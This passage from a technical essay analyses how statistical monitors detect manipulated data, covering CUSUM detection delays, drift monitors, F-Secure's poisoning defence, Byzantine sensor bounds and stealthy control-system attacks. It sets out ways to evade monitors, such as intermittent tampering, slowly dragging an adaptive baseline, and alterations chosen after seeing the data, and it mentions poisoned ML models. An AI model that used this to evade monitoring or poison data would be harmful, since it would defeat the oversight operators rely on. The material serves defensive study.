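With $g$ at 10,000 periods, $\ln g$ is 9.21. For normally distributed data, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.125 per period, so detection takes about 9.21/0.125, or 74, periods. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.005 per period, so detection takes about 1,840 periods.

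These figures are too high for small shifts, because honest data would then reach a threshold of $\ln g$ much less than once in 10,000 periods. The operator can lower the threshold until false alarms occur exactly once in 10,000 periods. The third column below uses more precise formulas for this case from *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026). The last column is for a separate test in each period with the same number of false alarms.

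| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with the lowered threshold | Delay with separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 periods | 49 periods | about 1,550 periods |
| 0.1 | 1,840 periods | 605 periods | about 6,800 periods |

The operator has to choose in advance what size of shift to tune the CUSUM for. If it is tuned for a shift of half a standard deviation, it needs about 1,500 periods to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Running several CUSUMs, each tuned for a different size, shortens the delay but adds false alarms.

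### What delay is worth to an attacker

With hourly readings, 74 periods are three days and 1,840 are eleven weeks. With daily readings, 1,840 periods are five years.

The value of the time before an alarm depends on whether small errors add up. Suppose a grid company pays a solar farm by its meter, and the honest readings scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours. If the farm overstates each hour by 5 kilowatt-hours, the alarm comes after 49 hours, and the farm has gained about 245 kilowatt-hours. If it overstates each hour by only 1, the alarm takes 605 hours and the farm gains 605. By the formulas of Ramtin and colleagues, the gain peaks at about 770 kilowatt-hours, when the farm overstates each hour by 0.35 for three months. For smaller overstatements, the delay approaches the wait for a false alarm, so it no longer grows fast enough to offset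 the smaller hourly gain.

A gambler who needs one unusually hot evening gains nothing from a tenth of a degree, however long it lasts.

An attacker who knows the rule can also delay the alarm by tampering intermittently. In the CUSUM set for half a standard deviation, each honest reading lowers the total on average by as much as a manipulated one raises it. Tampering only every other period therefore moves the alarm from 49 periods to roughly 200, and the attacker can submit about twice as many false readings before it sounds.

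### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but a monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise one. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the monitor runs indefinitely and the operator checks it at every step.

Farran describes such a monitor, PITMonitor, for models that forecast probabilities. It keeps a score that behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the data have changed. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

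For each outcome, the monitor records the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecast gave a 70 percent chance of at most 15 °C and the temperature was 15 °C, the record is 0.7. The monitor then ranks this number among all earlier ones and converts the rank to a position between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every position is equally likely. The monitor divides the range into 100 bins and bets on where the next position will fall, putting more money on bins that earlier positions fell into more often. If it has put 3 percent of its money on a bin and the next position falls there, its money triples.

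Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the monitor adds a small new stake at every step:

$$M_t = e_t \left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right)$$

Here $M_t$ is the capital and $e_t$ the factor by which the latest bet multiplied it. The stakes add up to one unit.

The simulated streams changed after 2,500 observations. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of them and detected the change in all the others. Its average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread in stages. An older method, ADWIN, did better in this test, with false alarms in 0.9 percent of streams and delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. However, ADWIN's guarantee applies to one stretch of data at a time, so its false alarms can accumulate in a longer stream.

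PITMonitor can also miss a patient attacker, because it ranks new observations against all earlier ones, including those collected after the manipulation began. The manipulated data gradually become part of the baseline, and if evidence of the change grows too slowly, it fades before the monitor raises an alarm.

### Drift alarms and attacks

Sequential tests can also raise alarms for harmless drift. In data from networks of connected devices, *Online AutoML* (2026) found no clear overlap between the alarms of a drift detector called EDDM and the records whose labels an attacker had swapped. The paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning. EDDM may also be a poor choice of detector, since it raised false alarms in 91 percent of streams in Farran's tests. However, he had to reduce the forecast errors to "large" or "small" before EDDM could use them.

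Other recent methods try to ignore harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) weights observations so that an anytime-valid test can allow for some shifts in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests only whether a model's average error has risen too far above its normal level. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) supports this approach because harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions. But harmful changes can happen without manipulation, and an attacker who wants one particular payment approved may leave the average error unchanged.

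Attackers can also target the drift detector itself. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so testing the classifier alone doesn't show how safe the two are together.

### A baseline that follows the attacker

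Engineers usually deal with drift by updating the model. Bhope and colleagues recommend small updates as new data arrive, before gradual changes build up. If the monitor updates its own baseline in this way, an attacker can gradually shift that baseline through a series of small manipulations.

Suppose the monitor calculates the weather station's usual difference from its neighbours as the average of the last $w$ days, and an attacker raises the reading by $r$ degrees more each day. The baseline then rises at the same rate, a little behind the readings. The gap between them settles at

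$$\text{gap} = \frac{r(w+1)}{2}$$

With a 30-day window and a rise of 0.01 °C a day, the gap is 0.16 °C, which a CUSUM set for half a degree would usually miss. After 500 days, the station reads 5 °C too high, an error as large as the jump at the Paris airport. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM would have raised an alarm after about eleven weeks, when the error was still below 0.8 °C.

### F-Secure's process-launch detector

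The Finnish security company F-Secure studied this problem in 2020 and 2021 in a detector that learns from many computers. Programs often start other programs. For example, a browser may open a PDF reader. The detector looks for common programs in a rare combination, such as Word starting the Windows command prompt, which often indicates an e-mail attack.

Each computer counts which programs started which others and sends its table of counts to a server. The server adds up the tables and scores each pair of programs $A$ and $B$, leaving aside some small constants, by

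$$\text{score} = \frac{P(A \text{ starts } B)}{P(A \text{ starts a program}) \times P(\text{a program starts } B)}$$

A score near zero means the pair occurs much less often than expected given how popular the two programs are. The detector sorts scores into categories, from common to extremely rare. It recalculates everything as new tables arrive from the computers it protects, so those computers also supply its baseline.

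F-Secure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* reports a test with 247 computers. A single compromised computer could make a suspicious launch pass as normal after one update. Some manipulations were small compared with the average of 91,000 launches reported per computer, and their effect was hard to distinguish from drift. Comparing computers with one another didn't help, because uncompromised ones differed too much. Comparing a computer with its own past exposed the larger manipulations but not the smallest.

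*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes the company's defence, EE-detection, which checks each table before the server adds it. For each of the nine rarer categories, EE-detection calculates the share of the computer's launches that fall into the category and the share that come from the category's most frequent pair. It then fits an elliptic envelope, a boundary around the values that unmanipulated tables normally have, and discards any table outside it.

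In tests with 3,149 tables, EE-detection found all 1,000 poisoned tables for each of five target pairs. When the attack was spread over 5 to 50 computers, EE-detection missed one table in total. Medians and trimmed means failed against five compromised computers in almost every case. At most five honest computers reported each target pair, so five compromised ones could equal or outnumber them.

At the setting used in these tests, EE-detection also flagged 6.1 percent of honest tables, which would be about 2,400 a day in a network of 40,000 computers. For everyday use, F-Secure chose a setting that flagged 0.1 percent, but the published detection rates don't apply to that setting.

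In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) describe the trial of EE-detection. They trained it on 250,000 tables from one week in June, then left it unchanged from July to October while the main detector relearned its baseline every day. Each day, EE-detection discarded between 20 and 80 of more than 40,000 tables, with no upward trend. The number discarded fluctuated most during the summer holidays. There were no known attacks during the trial, so it measured false alarms and stability but not protection against attacks.

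### Frozen baselines, longer windows and verified data

Freezing the baseline, as F-Secure did with EE-detection, gives an attacker few opportunities to influence it. Marchal and colleagues note that training every six months gives far fewer chances for poisoning than training every day. But if honest data change permanently, a frozen baseline will keep causing false alarms. After a permanent shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM in the example would raise an alarm about every 49 periods instead of every 10,000. F-Secure avoided this for three months by choosing features that stayed stable, but finding such features can require collecting a lot of data over a long period.

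A frozen baseline can include a margin for honest change. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) describes tests that tolerate a defined range of uncertainty instead of adapting to it. The designer finds the honest and manipulated distributions within that range that are hardest to tell apart, and builds the test for those. If the operator tolerates honest shifts of up to 0.3 standard deviations, an attack of 0.5 exceeds the tolerated shift by only 0.2, and the simple formula gives a detection delay of 460 periods instead of 74. An attack of 0.1 falls within the tolerated range.

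Using several time windows makes it harder for an attacker to shift the baseline gradually without being detected. In the weather example, a 365-day window would show a gap of 1.83 °C instead of 0.16 °C, so the attacker would have to change the readings twelve times more slowly to keep the gap as small. The long window also reacts to genuine changes that build up over a year, such as a growing tree that shades the thermometer, and keeps reacting for months after they end. Each additional window either adds false alarms or requires stricter thresholds.

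The third option is to update the baseline only from verified data. A technician could visit the station twice a year with a calibrated thermometer, and only those measurements would update the baseline. The slow attack above could then add at most about 1.8 °C before the next visit. But if someone puts up a building beside the station the day after a visit, the operator must tolerate half a year of alarms or pay for another visit. Verified data may also be too few or too unusual to represent normal conditions. For example, if a bank uses only payments its staff have investigated, its baseline will come mostly from suspicious payments.

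For an important source, it is safer to use a fixed or verified baseline, with a faster-moving one alongside it to detect sudden changes. The operator should require approval for every update to the fixed baseline.

### After the alarm

The response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Closer sampling does little harm if the alarm is false, so it can start early. In the example with a shift of half a standard deviation, a lower warning threshold that unmanipulated data reach about once every 100 periods would detect the shift after about 15 periods instead of 49. The operator could then request more frequent readings, install a second instrument or re-run more of the processing. The operator shouldn't announce the closer sampling, because the attacker could pause the manipulation.

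Temporarily excluding suspect sources suits networks with many similar sources. The tables F-Secure discarded contained at most 0.15 percent of the day's launches, and most of the affected computers were flagged only once, so their next tables counted as usual. But excluding one of five hospitals, or a satellite operator that supplies much of a forecast's data, could do more damage than the suspected manipulation.

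The operator also must decide how far back to exclude data, since the change began before the alarm. PITMonitor estimates the starting point, with an average error of 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For the change that spread in stages, the average error was 1,839, because the estimate tends to fall at the strongest stage instead of the first. After a slow attack, an operator who trusted such an estimate would keep the earliest manipulated data in the baseline.

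Human investigation is the most expensive response, so it should start with repeated alarms. A few dozen of F-Secure's computers were flagged between 10 and 45 times in 93 days. If the flags had fallen at random, even a second one would have been unusual. The researchers examined 20 of these computers:

| What they found | Computers |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software | 4 |
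| Newly installed monitoring software | 3 |
| Software installation, updates or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Authorised security tests | 2 |
| A malfunction | 1 |
| Unusual work, such as malware analysis | 1 |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 |

None of these computers was being used to poison the baseline deliberately. Patel still thought it was right to exclude four: the malfunctioning computer, the one used for unusual work and the two under security tests. Their data could have trained the detector to accept dangerous launches as normal. The servers and the computers with rare software were doing legitimate work, but only an investigation could establish that.

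## How much an attacker can change without being detected

A better test would have caught some of the manipulations that got past the monitors in earlier sections. Others would get past any test, because the manipulated data are too similar to honest data. Theorems from statistics and information theory show how large such changes can be. These theorems describe the best possible monitor under their assumptions, so a real monitor will usually miss more.

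### Small changes to many readings

The total variation distance limits a test's power on a set of $n$ readings just as it does on a single one. With $P^n$ and $Q^n$ as the honest and manipulated distributions of the whole set,

$$\text{power} - \alpha \le TV(P^n, Q^n)$$

This distance is often hard to calculate, but a standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Since the divergence adds up over independent readings,

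$$\text{power} - \alpha \le \sqrt{\frac{n\,D(Q \,\|\, P)}{2}}$$

If an attacker shifts a bell curve by $\delta$ standard deviations, the divergence per reading is $\delta^2/2$, and the limit becomes $\delta\sqrt{n}/2$. With 10,000 readings and a shift of 0.001 standard deviations, the limit is 0.05. A test with a false alarm rate of 1 percent then has at most a 6 percent chance of detecting the shift, whatever statistic it uses.

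For a bell curve, the best test simply averages the readings, so its power is easy to work out exactly:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Power can exceed the false alarm rate by at most | Power of the best test at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 points | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 50 points | 9% |
| 0.05 | no useful limit | 99.6% |

If the weather station's readings have a standard deviation of 1 °C, 10,000 of them would expose a lasting error of 0.05 °C but not one of 0.001 °C. Detecting the smaller error with 90 percent power would take about 13 million readings. A station that records one reading per second collects that many in 150 days, but one that records hourly would need almost 1,500 years.

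Because the detectable shift shrinks only with the square root of $n$, an attacker can still build up a larger total error over more readings. Suppose that for each $n$ he chooses the shift that the best test would detect 9 percent of the time. His errors then add up to 100 standard deviations over 10,000 readings and 200 over 40,000.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the honest distribution exactly. If the operator has to estimate the honest average from another 10,000 readings, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 falls from 99.6 to 89 percent. If successive readings share the same errors, so that 10,000 of them contain only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the chance is 23 percent.

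### Why a hidden change is often harmless

The same inequality applies to any decision a system computes from the readings. If an attacker shifts each of 10,000 readings by 0.001 standard deviations, the probability of any given decision changes by at most 5 percentage points. An attacker who wants to change a decision reliably therefore has to make a change that some test could detect, as long as the monitor has access to all the data the system uses.

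However, that test may be useless in practice. To catch false hurricanes like those in the attack on GenCast, a monitor could flag every forecast of a hurricane near a given city. It would catch nearly all such attacks and rarely raise a false alarm, because hurricanes are rare. But it would also flag every correct forecast of a hurricane there, so staff would have to doubt the forecasts that matter most.

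The data alone do not show whether the hurricane is real. The most harmful hidden attacks therefore leave the data looking ordinary but make them no longer match reality.

### The share of sources that makes reports worthless

Suppose many sensors report whether a pipe is leaking. Each is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a leak. An attacker controls a share $\gamma$ of them and makes them always reverse their reports. The central monitor knows the share but not which sensors are compromised. The probability that a report says "leak" is

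$$0.9(1-\gamma) + 0.1\gamma \quad \text{if there is a leak}$$

$$0.1(1-\gamma) + 0.9\gamma \quad \text{if there is none}$$

The difference between the two is $0.8(1-2\gamma)$, which is zero when $\gamma$ is one half. A report of a leak is then as likely when the pipe is sound as when it is leaking, and adding more sensors does not help. More accurate sensors would increase the 0.8 but leave the limit at one half.

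Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove this for sensors of any accuracy better than chance. They also cover compromised sensors that reverse only some of their reports. If these reverse a share $r_1$ of "leak" reports and $r_0$ of "no leak" reports, the data become worthless when

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{r_1 + r_0}$$

An attacker who controls more than half the sensors does more damage by reversing only some of their reports. If he controls 80 percent of the sensors and reverses every report from them, only 26 percent of all reports are correct, and an analyst who knows this can invert each report. Reversing 62.5 percent of the reports from his sensors makes the data worthless.

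The attacker's best choice below one half also depends on how common leaks are. In one of the paper's examples, the signal is present 90 percent of the time, and sensors detect it 80 percent of the time with 10 percent false alarms. In this case, an attacker who does not know how the monitor combines the reports does best by reversing only the positive reports.

### Compromised sensors that know the truth

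A compromised sensor that reverses its own reading is sometimes right by accident, because the reading was wrong to begin with. Marano, Matta and Tong assumed in 2009 that compromised sensors know the true state. These can report "no leak" whenever there is a leak and "leak" whenever there is none. The probabilities of a "leak" report are then $0.9(1-\gamma)$ with a leak and $0.1(1-\gamma)+\gamma$ without one. They are equal when

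$$0.8(1-\gamma) = \gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.44$$

The 0.8 is the total variation distance between an honest sensor's reports in the two states. In general, honest sensors contribute a difference of $(1-\gamma)TV$, and compromised ones can cancel at most $\gamma$ of it, so the share needed is

$$\gamma = \frac{TV}{1+TV}$$

| Sensors are right | Share needed if the attacker reverses readings | Share needed if he knows the truth |
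|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 50% | 17% |
| 75% of the time | 50% | 33% |
| 90% of the time | 50% | 44% |
| 99% of the time | 50% | 49% |

Better sensors now raise the limit, though never above 50 percent. Repeated reports also raise it. If the monitor evaluates three reports from each sensor together while the state stays the same, the limit for sensors that are right 90 percent of the time rises from 44 to 49 percent. This works only if the attacker can't switch to different sensors between reports.

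Kailkhura and colleagues assume that attackers know the true state in order to obtain a bound, though they consider it obvious that real attackers do not. The assumption may be less unrealistic if the compromised sensors share their readings, because the majority of nine sensors, each right 90 percent of the time, is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases.

An attacker below the limit can still make detection much slower. If the attacker controls 40 percent of these sensors and knows the truth, the average evidence in one report drops from 1.76 to 0.013 units of KL divergence, and the monitor needs about 137 times as many reports for the same confidence. A method that makes no allowance for false reports can fail with far fewer compromised sensors. According to *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013), one sensor sending false reports is enough to make CUSUM's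 detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of with its logarithm.

### A compromised majority by bad luck

In small networks, attackers can end up controlling most of the sensors by chance. *Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (Kallas, 2024) compares ways of combining reports from 20 sensors that are right 90 percent of the time. In one set of simulations, each sensor had the same, independent probability of being compromised. The monitor had reports on four successive states, so it could look for sensors that repeatedly contradicted the rest.

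| Probability that a sensor is compromised | Errors with a simple majority vote | Errors with the optimum rule | Chance of a compromised majority, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 23.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| 45% | 36.2% | 33.1% | 32.9% |

The last column, calculated separately, accounts for nearly all the optimum rule's errors. When most sensors reverse their reports, the data look just like those an honest majority would send if the true state were the opposite, so no method of combining the reports can tell the two cases apart.

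Kallas also reports a neural network that made no errors in any of these three cases. This result can't be fairly compared with the optimum rule's, since no method can beat that rule under the same conditions. The optimum rule's figures assume that attacker and monitor have each chosen the best response to the other, while the network was trained and tested on a generated mixture of attacks.

With exactly nine compromised sensors out of 20, the optimum rule's error was 5.5 percent, because the honest sensors were always in the majority. An operator who can guarantee a cap on the number of compromised sensors, for example by buying from several unrelated manufacturers, is much better off than one who knows only the average number.

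What an attacker can change depends on the share of reports they control, which can differ from their share of devices. In a network where ten relays each pass on the reports of ten sensors, an attacker who takes over five relays can falsify half of all reports. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) therefore treats the network's layout as part of its defence. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) describes a similar problem with authentication, where an attacker who takes over a sensor's credentials can receive its true report and send the monitor a false one under the sensor's name.

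### Letting the monitor refuse to answer

A monitor can decline to choose between "leak" and "no leak". *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies tests that may do this when someone has tampered with the data. Declining counts as an error only if the data are clean.

With the same sensors and a very large number of reports, the monitor would announce a leak only if close to 90 percent of reports said so, and no leak if close to 10 percent did. To make it announce a leak in a sound pipe, the attacker has to raise the share of "leak" reports from 10 to 90 percent. If he controls a random selection of the reports, that requires

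$$0.1(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 0.9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \approx 0.89$$

If the monitor can't abstain, the attacker needs to control only 44 percent of the reports to make its decision a coin toss. But letting it abstain gives him an easy way to stop it from working. If there is a leak and he controls 5 percent of 10,000 reports, he can lower the share of "leak" reports from 90 to 85.5 percent. Without tampering, the share would rarely stray from 90 percent by even one point, so a strict monitor would decline to answer, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to delay a repair.

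The attackers in this study see all the data before they choose their false reports. Managoli and colleagues prove that if chance decides which reports the attackers can replace, seeing the data first does not change how fast the error probability falls as the sample grows. Choosing which reports to replace helps an attacker more. In the example, an attacker who replaces only "no leak" reports needs 80 percent of the reports instead of 89 percent.

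### Changes chosen after seeing the data

An attacker with access to a whole database can choose which readings to change and how to change them. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) calculates how many changes can go undetected. The original readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker sees all of them, then moves each one up or down by a fixed amount $a$ or leaves it alone. The operator knows $a$ but not which readings have changed.

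For $a=2$, divide the scale into bands two standard deviations wide and colour them alternately white and grey, with the middle band white. The white bands contain 68.5 percent of honest readings and the grey bands 31.5 percent. Every change moves a reading into a neighbouring band of the other colour. To keep these proportions unchanged, the attacker must move as many readings from white to grey as from grey to white. Only 31.5 percent of readings start in grey bands, so he can move at most that share in each direction, or about 63 percent of all readings.

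If he changes more, a count of the colours will expose him, given enough data. If he changes slightly less, Smirnov proves that he can make the altered readings follow the original bell curve, so that hardly any test does better than guessing. The share that must stay unchanged is

$$G(a) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(e^{-\pi^2/2a^2} - \frac{1}{3}e^{-9\pi^2/2a^2} + \frac{1}{5}e^{-25\pi^2/2a^2} - \dots\right)$$

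| Size of each change, in standard deviations | Share of readings that the attacker can change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.5% |

Keeping the test secret does not help the operator, because this attacker ignores the test and imitates honest data.

An attacker who sees the data before changing it is much harder to detect. Suppose an attacker moves each of 10,000 readings up or down by half a standard deviation. Picking the directions at random raises the variance by 25 percent, which a simple variance test is practically certain to flag. But if the attacker picks them after seeing the readings, Smirnov's result implies that the altered set is almost indistinguishable from an unaltered one.

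The changes do not harm anyone who uses only the overall distribution, because the average and spread stay the same, apart from chance. They can harm someone who relies on individual readings. For example, if the readings are a station's daily differences from its neighbours, the attacker could change −2 to 3 on the day of a bet, since 3 is rare but does occur in unaltered data. The attacker could not add 5 to an ordinary reading near zero without creating a value that almost never occurs in unaltered data.

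The attacker must also see the complete set of readings before handing over any of it. Someone who can edit the archive is able to do this, but a person who heats a thermometer one evening does not know next month's readings. An operator can therefore weaken this attack by having each instrument commit to its readings as it takes them, so that the attacker has to choose each change without knowing the later readings.

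The theorem covers only readings that are independent and follow a known bell curve. An operator who compares the readings with other measurements, such as humidity, has information that the attacker's calculation leaves out.

### Stealth and damage in control systems

In a controlled process, an attacker can also tamper with the commands. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers a controller that sends commands to a machine over a network and receives measurements back. The controller uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from earlier measurements and the commands. An attacker replaces the commands, and the controller tries to detect this from the measurements.

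The paper measures stealth by the average KL divergence per period, here called $s$, between the measurements with and without the attack. For any detector that catches most attacks, the false alarm rate can't fall much faster than $e^{-sk}$ over $k$ periods. An attacker with a smaller $s$ stays hidden longer but can do less damage, which the paper measures by the error in the controller's predictions.

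For a machine with one sensor, the most that the attacker can do is multiply the variance of the prediction errors by $d$, the solution above 1 of

$$d = 1 + 2s + \ln d$$

Suppose the sensor measures the level of a tank, and the prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The last column shows roughly how long the best detector takes to reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

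| Stealth level $s$ | Largest standard deviation under attack | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 cm | 92 periods |
| 0.01 | 1.10 cm | 921 periods |
| 0.001 | 1.03 cm | 9,210 periods |

To stay hidden a hundred times as long, an attacker has to reduce the added variance by a factor of about twelve. At $s=0$, the attack is perfectly hidden and does no damage.

This is consistent with the perfectly hidden attacks on power grids, where the attacker falsifies the meter readings. Here, the measurements are genuine, and the theorem assumes that any change the attacker makes to the process leaves some trace in them. The theorem also measures damage as a long-run average, which a brief attack that makes the tank overflow might hardly affect.

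A monitor can detect the attack from the measurements if the prediction errors become correlated over time or no longer follow the usual bell curve. The best attack avoids this correlation by adding carefully shaped random noise to the commands, which keeps successive errors independent and makes them only slightly larger.

To do the most damage without being detected, the attacker must know how the machine responds to commands, how noisy it is, and which commands the controller is sending. Bai and colleagues find that also knowing the machine's current state does not let the attacker do more damage. The operator should therefore keep the commands secret, for instance by encrypting them. Extra sensors may also help. If there are more measured outputs than command inputs, the same limit on damage applies, but the attacker may not be able to reach it.

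### Private and compressed reports

Methods that protect the privacy of honest sources also increase the effect of false reports. Under local differential privacy, each source adds randomness to its report before sending it. The privacy level $\epsilon$ limits how much a report can reveal by requiring that no report be more than $e^\epsilon$ times as likely for one true value as for another. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy.

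For example, suppose 30 percent of people have a disease, and a server asks each person whether they have it. Each person answers truthfully with probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$ and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The server knows this probability and corrects for it. An attacker then makes 1 percent of the participants always answer "yes".

| Privacy level | Honest people report truthfully | Server's estimate under attack |
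|---|---|---|
| No added randomness | 100% | 30.7% |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 73% | 31.3% |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 52.5% | 40.2% |

At the strictest level, a healthy population and a sick one differ only slightly in the number of "yes" reports. The server has to multiply this difference by about twenty to correct for the randomness, which also multiplies the effect of any false reports by the same factor.

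Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) work out the general effect on testing in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*. Each of $n$ sources has one record with one of $k$ possible values. The server tests whether the records follow a given reference distribution, but an attacker sees all the reports and rewrites a share $\gamma$ of them. The paper studies how far the records' distribution must be from the reference, in total variation distance, for the server to answer correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

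| Reports | Distance needed because of chance | Added by manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $\dfrac{k^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}$ | $\gamma + \sqrt{\dfrac{k\gamma}{n}} + \sqrt[4]{\dfrac{k\gamma^2}{n}}$ |
| Private, at level $\epsilon$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k}}{\epsilon\sqrt{n}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k}}{\epsilon}\,\gamma$ |
| Compressed to $\ell$ bits | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k}}{2^{\ell/4}\sqrt{n}}$ | at least $\sqrt{\dfrac{k}{2^\ell}}\left(\gamma + \sqrt{\dfrac{2^\ell\gamma}{n}}\right)$ |

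The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the limits grow but not their exact values. With a million sources, 100 possible values and 1 percent of reports manipulated, the manipulation terms are about 0.02 for complete reports, 0.10 for private reports with $\epsilon=1$, and at least 0.07 for single-bit reports. The terms for chance are all 0.01 or less.

Increasing the number of sources to four million would halve the chance terms but leave the manipulation term for private reports at 0.10, if the attacker still controls 1 percent of the sources. The operator could halve the manipulation term by grouping ages more widely, so that there are 25 possible values instead of 100, but changes within a group would then be undetectable.

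Even with complete reports, an attacker can hide more than the share $\gamma$ would suggest. Suppose the server has 10,000 records, and honest records spread evenly over a million possible values. On average, 50 pairs of records will match by chance. If the records come from only half of the possible values, the distance from the reference is 0.5, and about 100 pairs will match. A test that counts matches would easily detect this. But an attacker who sees the records can bring the count back to normal by rewriting 50 of them, or 0.5 percent, to break up 50 matching pairs.

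Acharya and colleagues base their proofs on the number of reports an attacker would have to rewrite to turn a typical set from one distribution into a typical set from another. If that number is, on average, at most half the number of reports the attacker controls, no test can reliably distinguish the two distributions.

These results apply when each source sends one record. When each source sends many records, as a hospital does, other research cited in the paper shows that the error that manipulation causes in an estimated distribution can be much smaller than $\gamma$.

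### Which investments help

An operator can waste money by improving something that does not affect the limit in question:

| Threat | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | More independent readings, less noisy instruments, a better-known baseline | More readings that share the same errors |
| Many compromised sources | Protecting sources and relays, limiting how many one attacker can reach | More sources, if the attacker gains the same share of them |
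| Changes made after seeing the data | Committing to each reading immediately | Keeping the test secret |
| False commands | Secret commands, more sensors than command inputs | Hiding only the machine's current state |
| False reports among private ones | Fewer possible values, weaker privacy | More sources, if the compromised share stays the same |

*Distributed Inference and Learning with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, 2016) describes other defences. Some learn over time which sources are compromised, and others use error-correcting codes to tolerate some false reports.

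A single protected source can be more useful than many ordinary ones. Suppose half of the leak sensors always reverse their reports. Over time, the sensors form two equally large groups that contradict each other, and nothing in their reports shows which group is correct. If the operator adds one protected sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, it will usually agree with the correct group. After five separate occasions, the operator can choose the group it agreed with more often and be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

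The attacker could disguise the groups by reversing only some of his sensors' reports. But if he controls half of the sensors, he has to reverse all of their reports to make the data worthless, so the disguised data would still contain some usable information.

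## Manipulation that agreement between systems cannot reveal

Comparison cannot detect a manipulation when everything the operator compares agrees, however many readings the operator collects. This can happen when two systems share the same corrupted model, when a model misbehaves only on inputs that nobody tests, when a few poisoned documents go unnoticed among millions, or when sensors accurately record a staged scene.

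### Two systems with the same fault

Suppose a bank re-runs a sample of its fraud scores on a second computer, and both computers downloaded the scoring model from the same supplier. If an attacker altered the model before the download so that it approves their payments, every re-run will reproduce the original score exactly, and the comparison will not reveal the alteration. The same can happen if the two systems share a corrupted dataset or software library.

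A reference system built by somebody else helps only if the two systems fail on different inputs. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both fail on only 0.01 percent of inputs, so comparing them catches 99 percent of either system's errors. If the two systems make exactly the same errors, the comparison catches none of them.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with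 those of a well-tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

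The number of errors a comparison can reveal depends heavily on which two programs are compared. One program from California failed 97 times, and one program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.2. An operator who used the Virginia program as the reference could have missed almost all of the California program's errors. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on an input where a Virginia program also failed.

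These counts may overstate the problem for a monitor. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input but give different outputs, which a comparison would reveal.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

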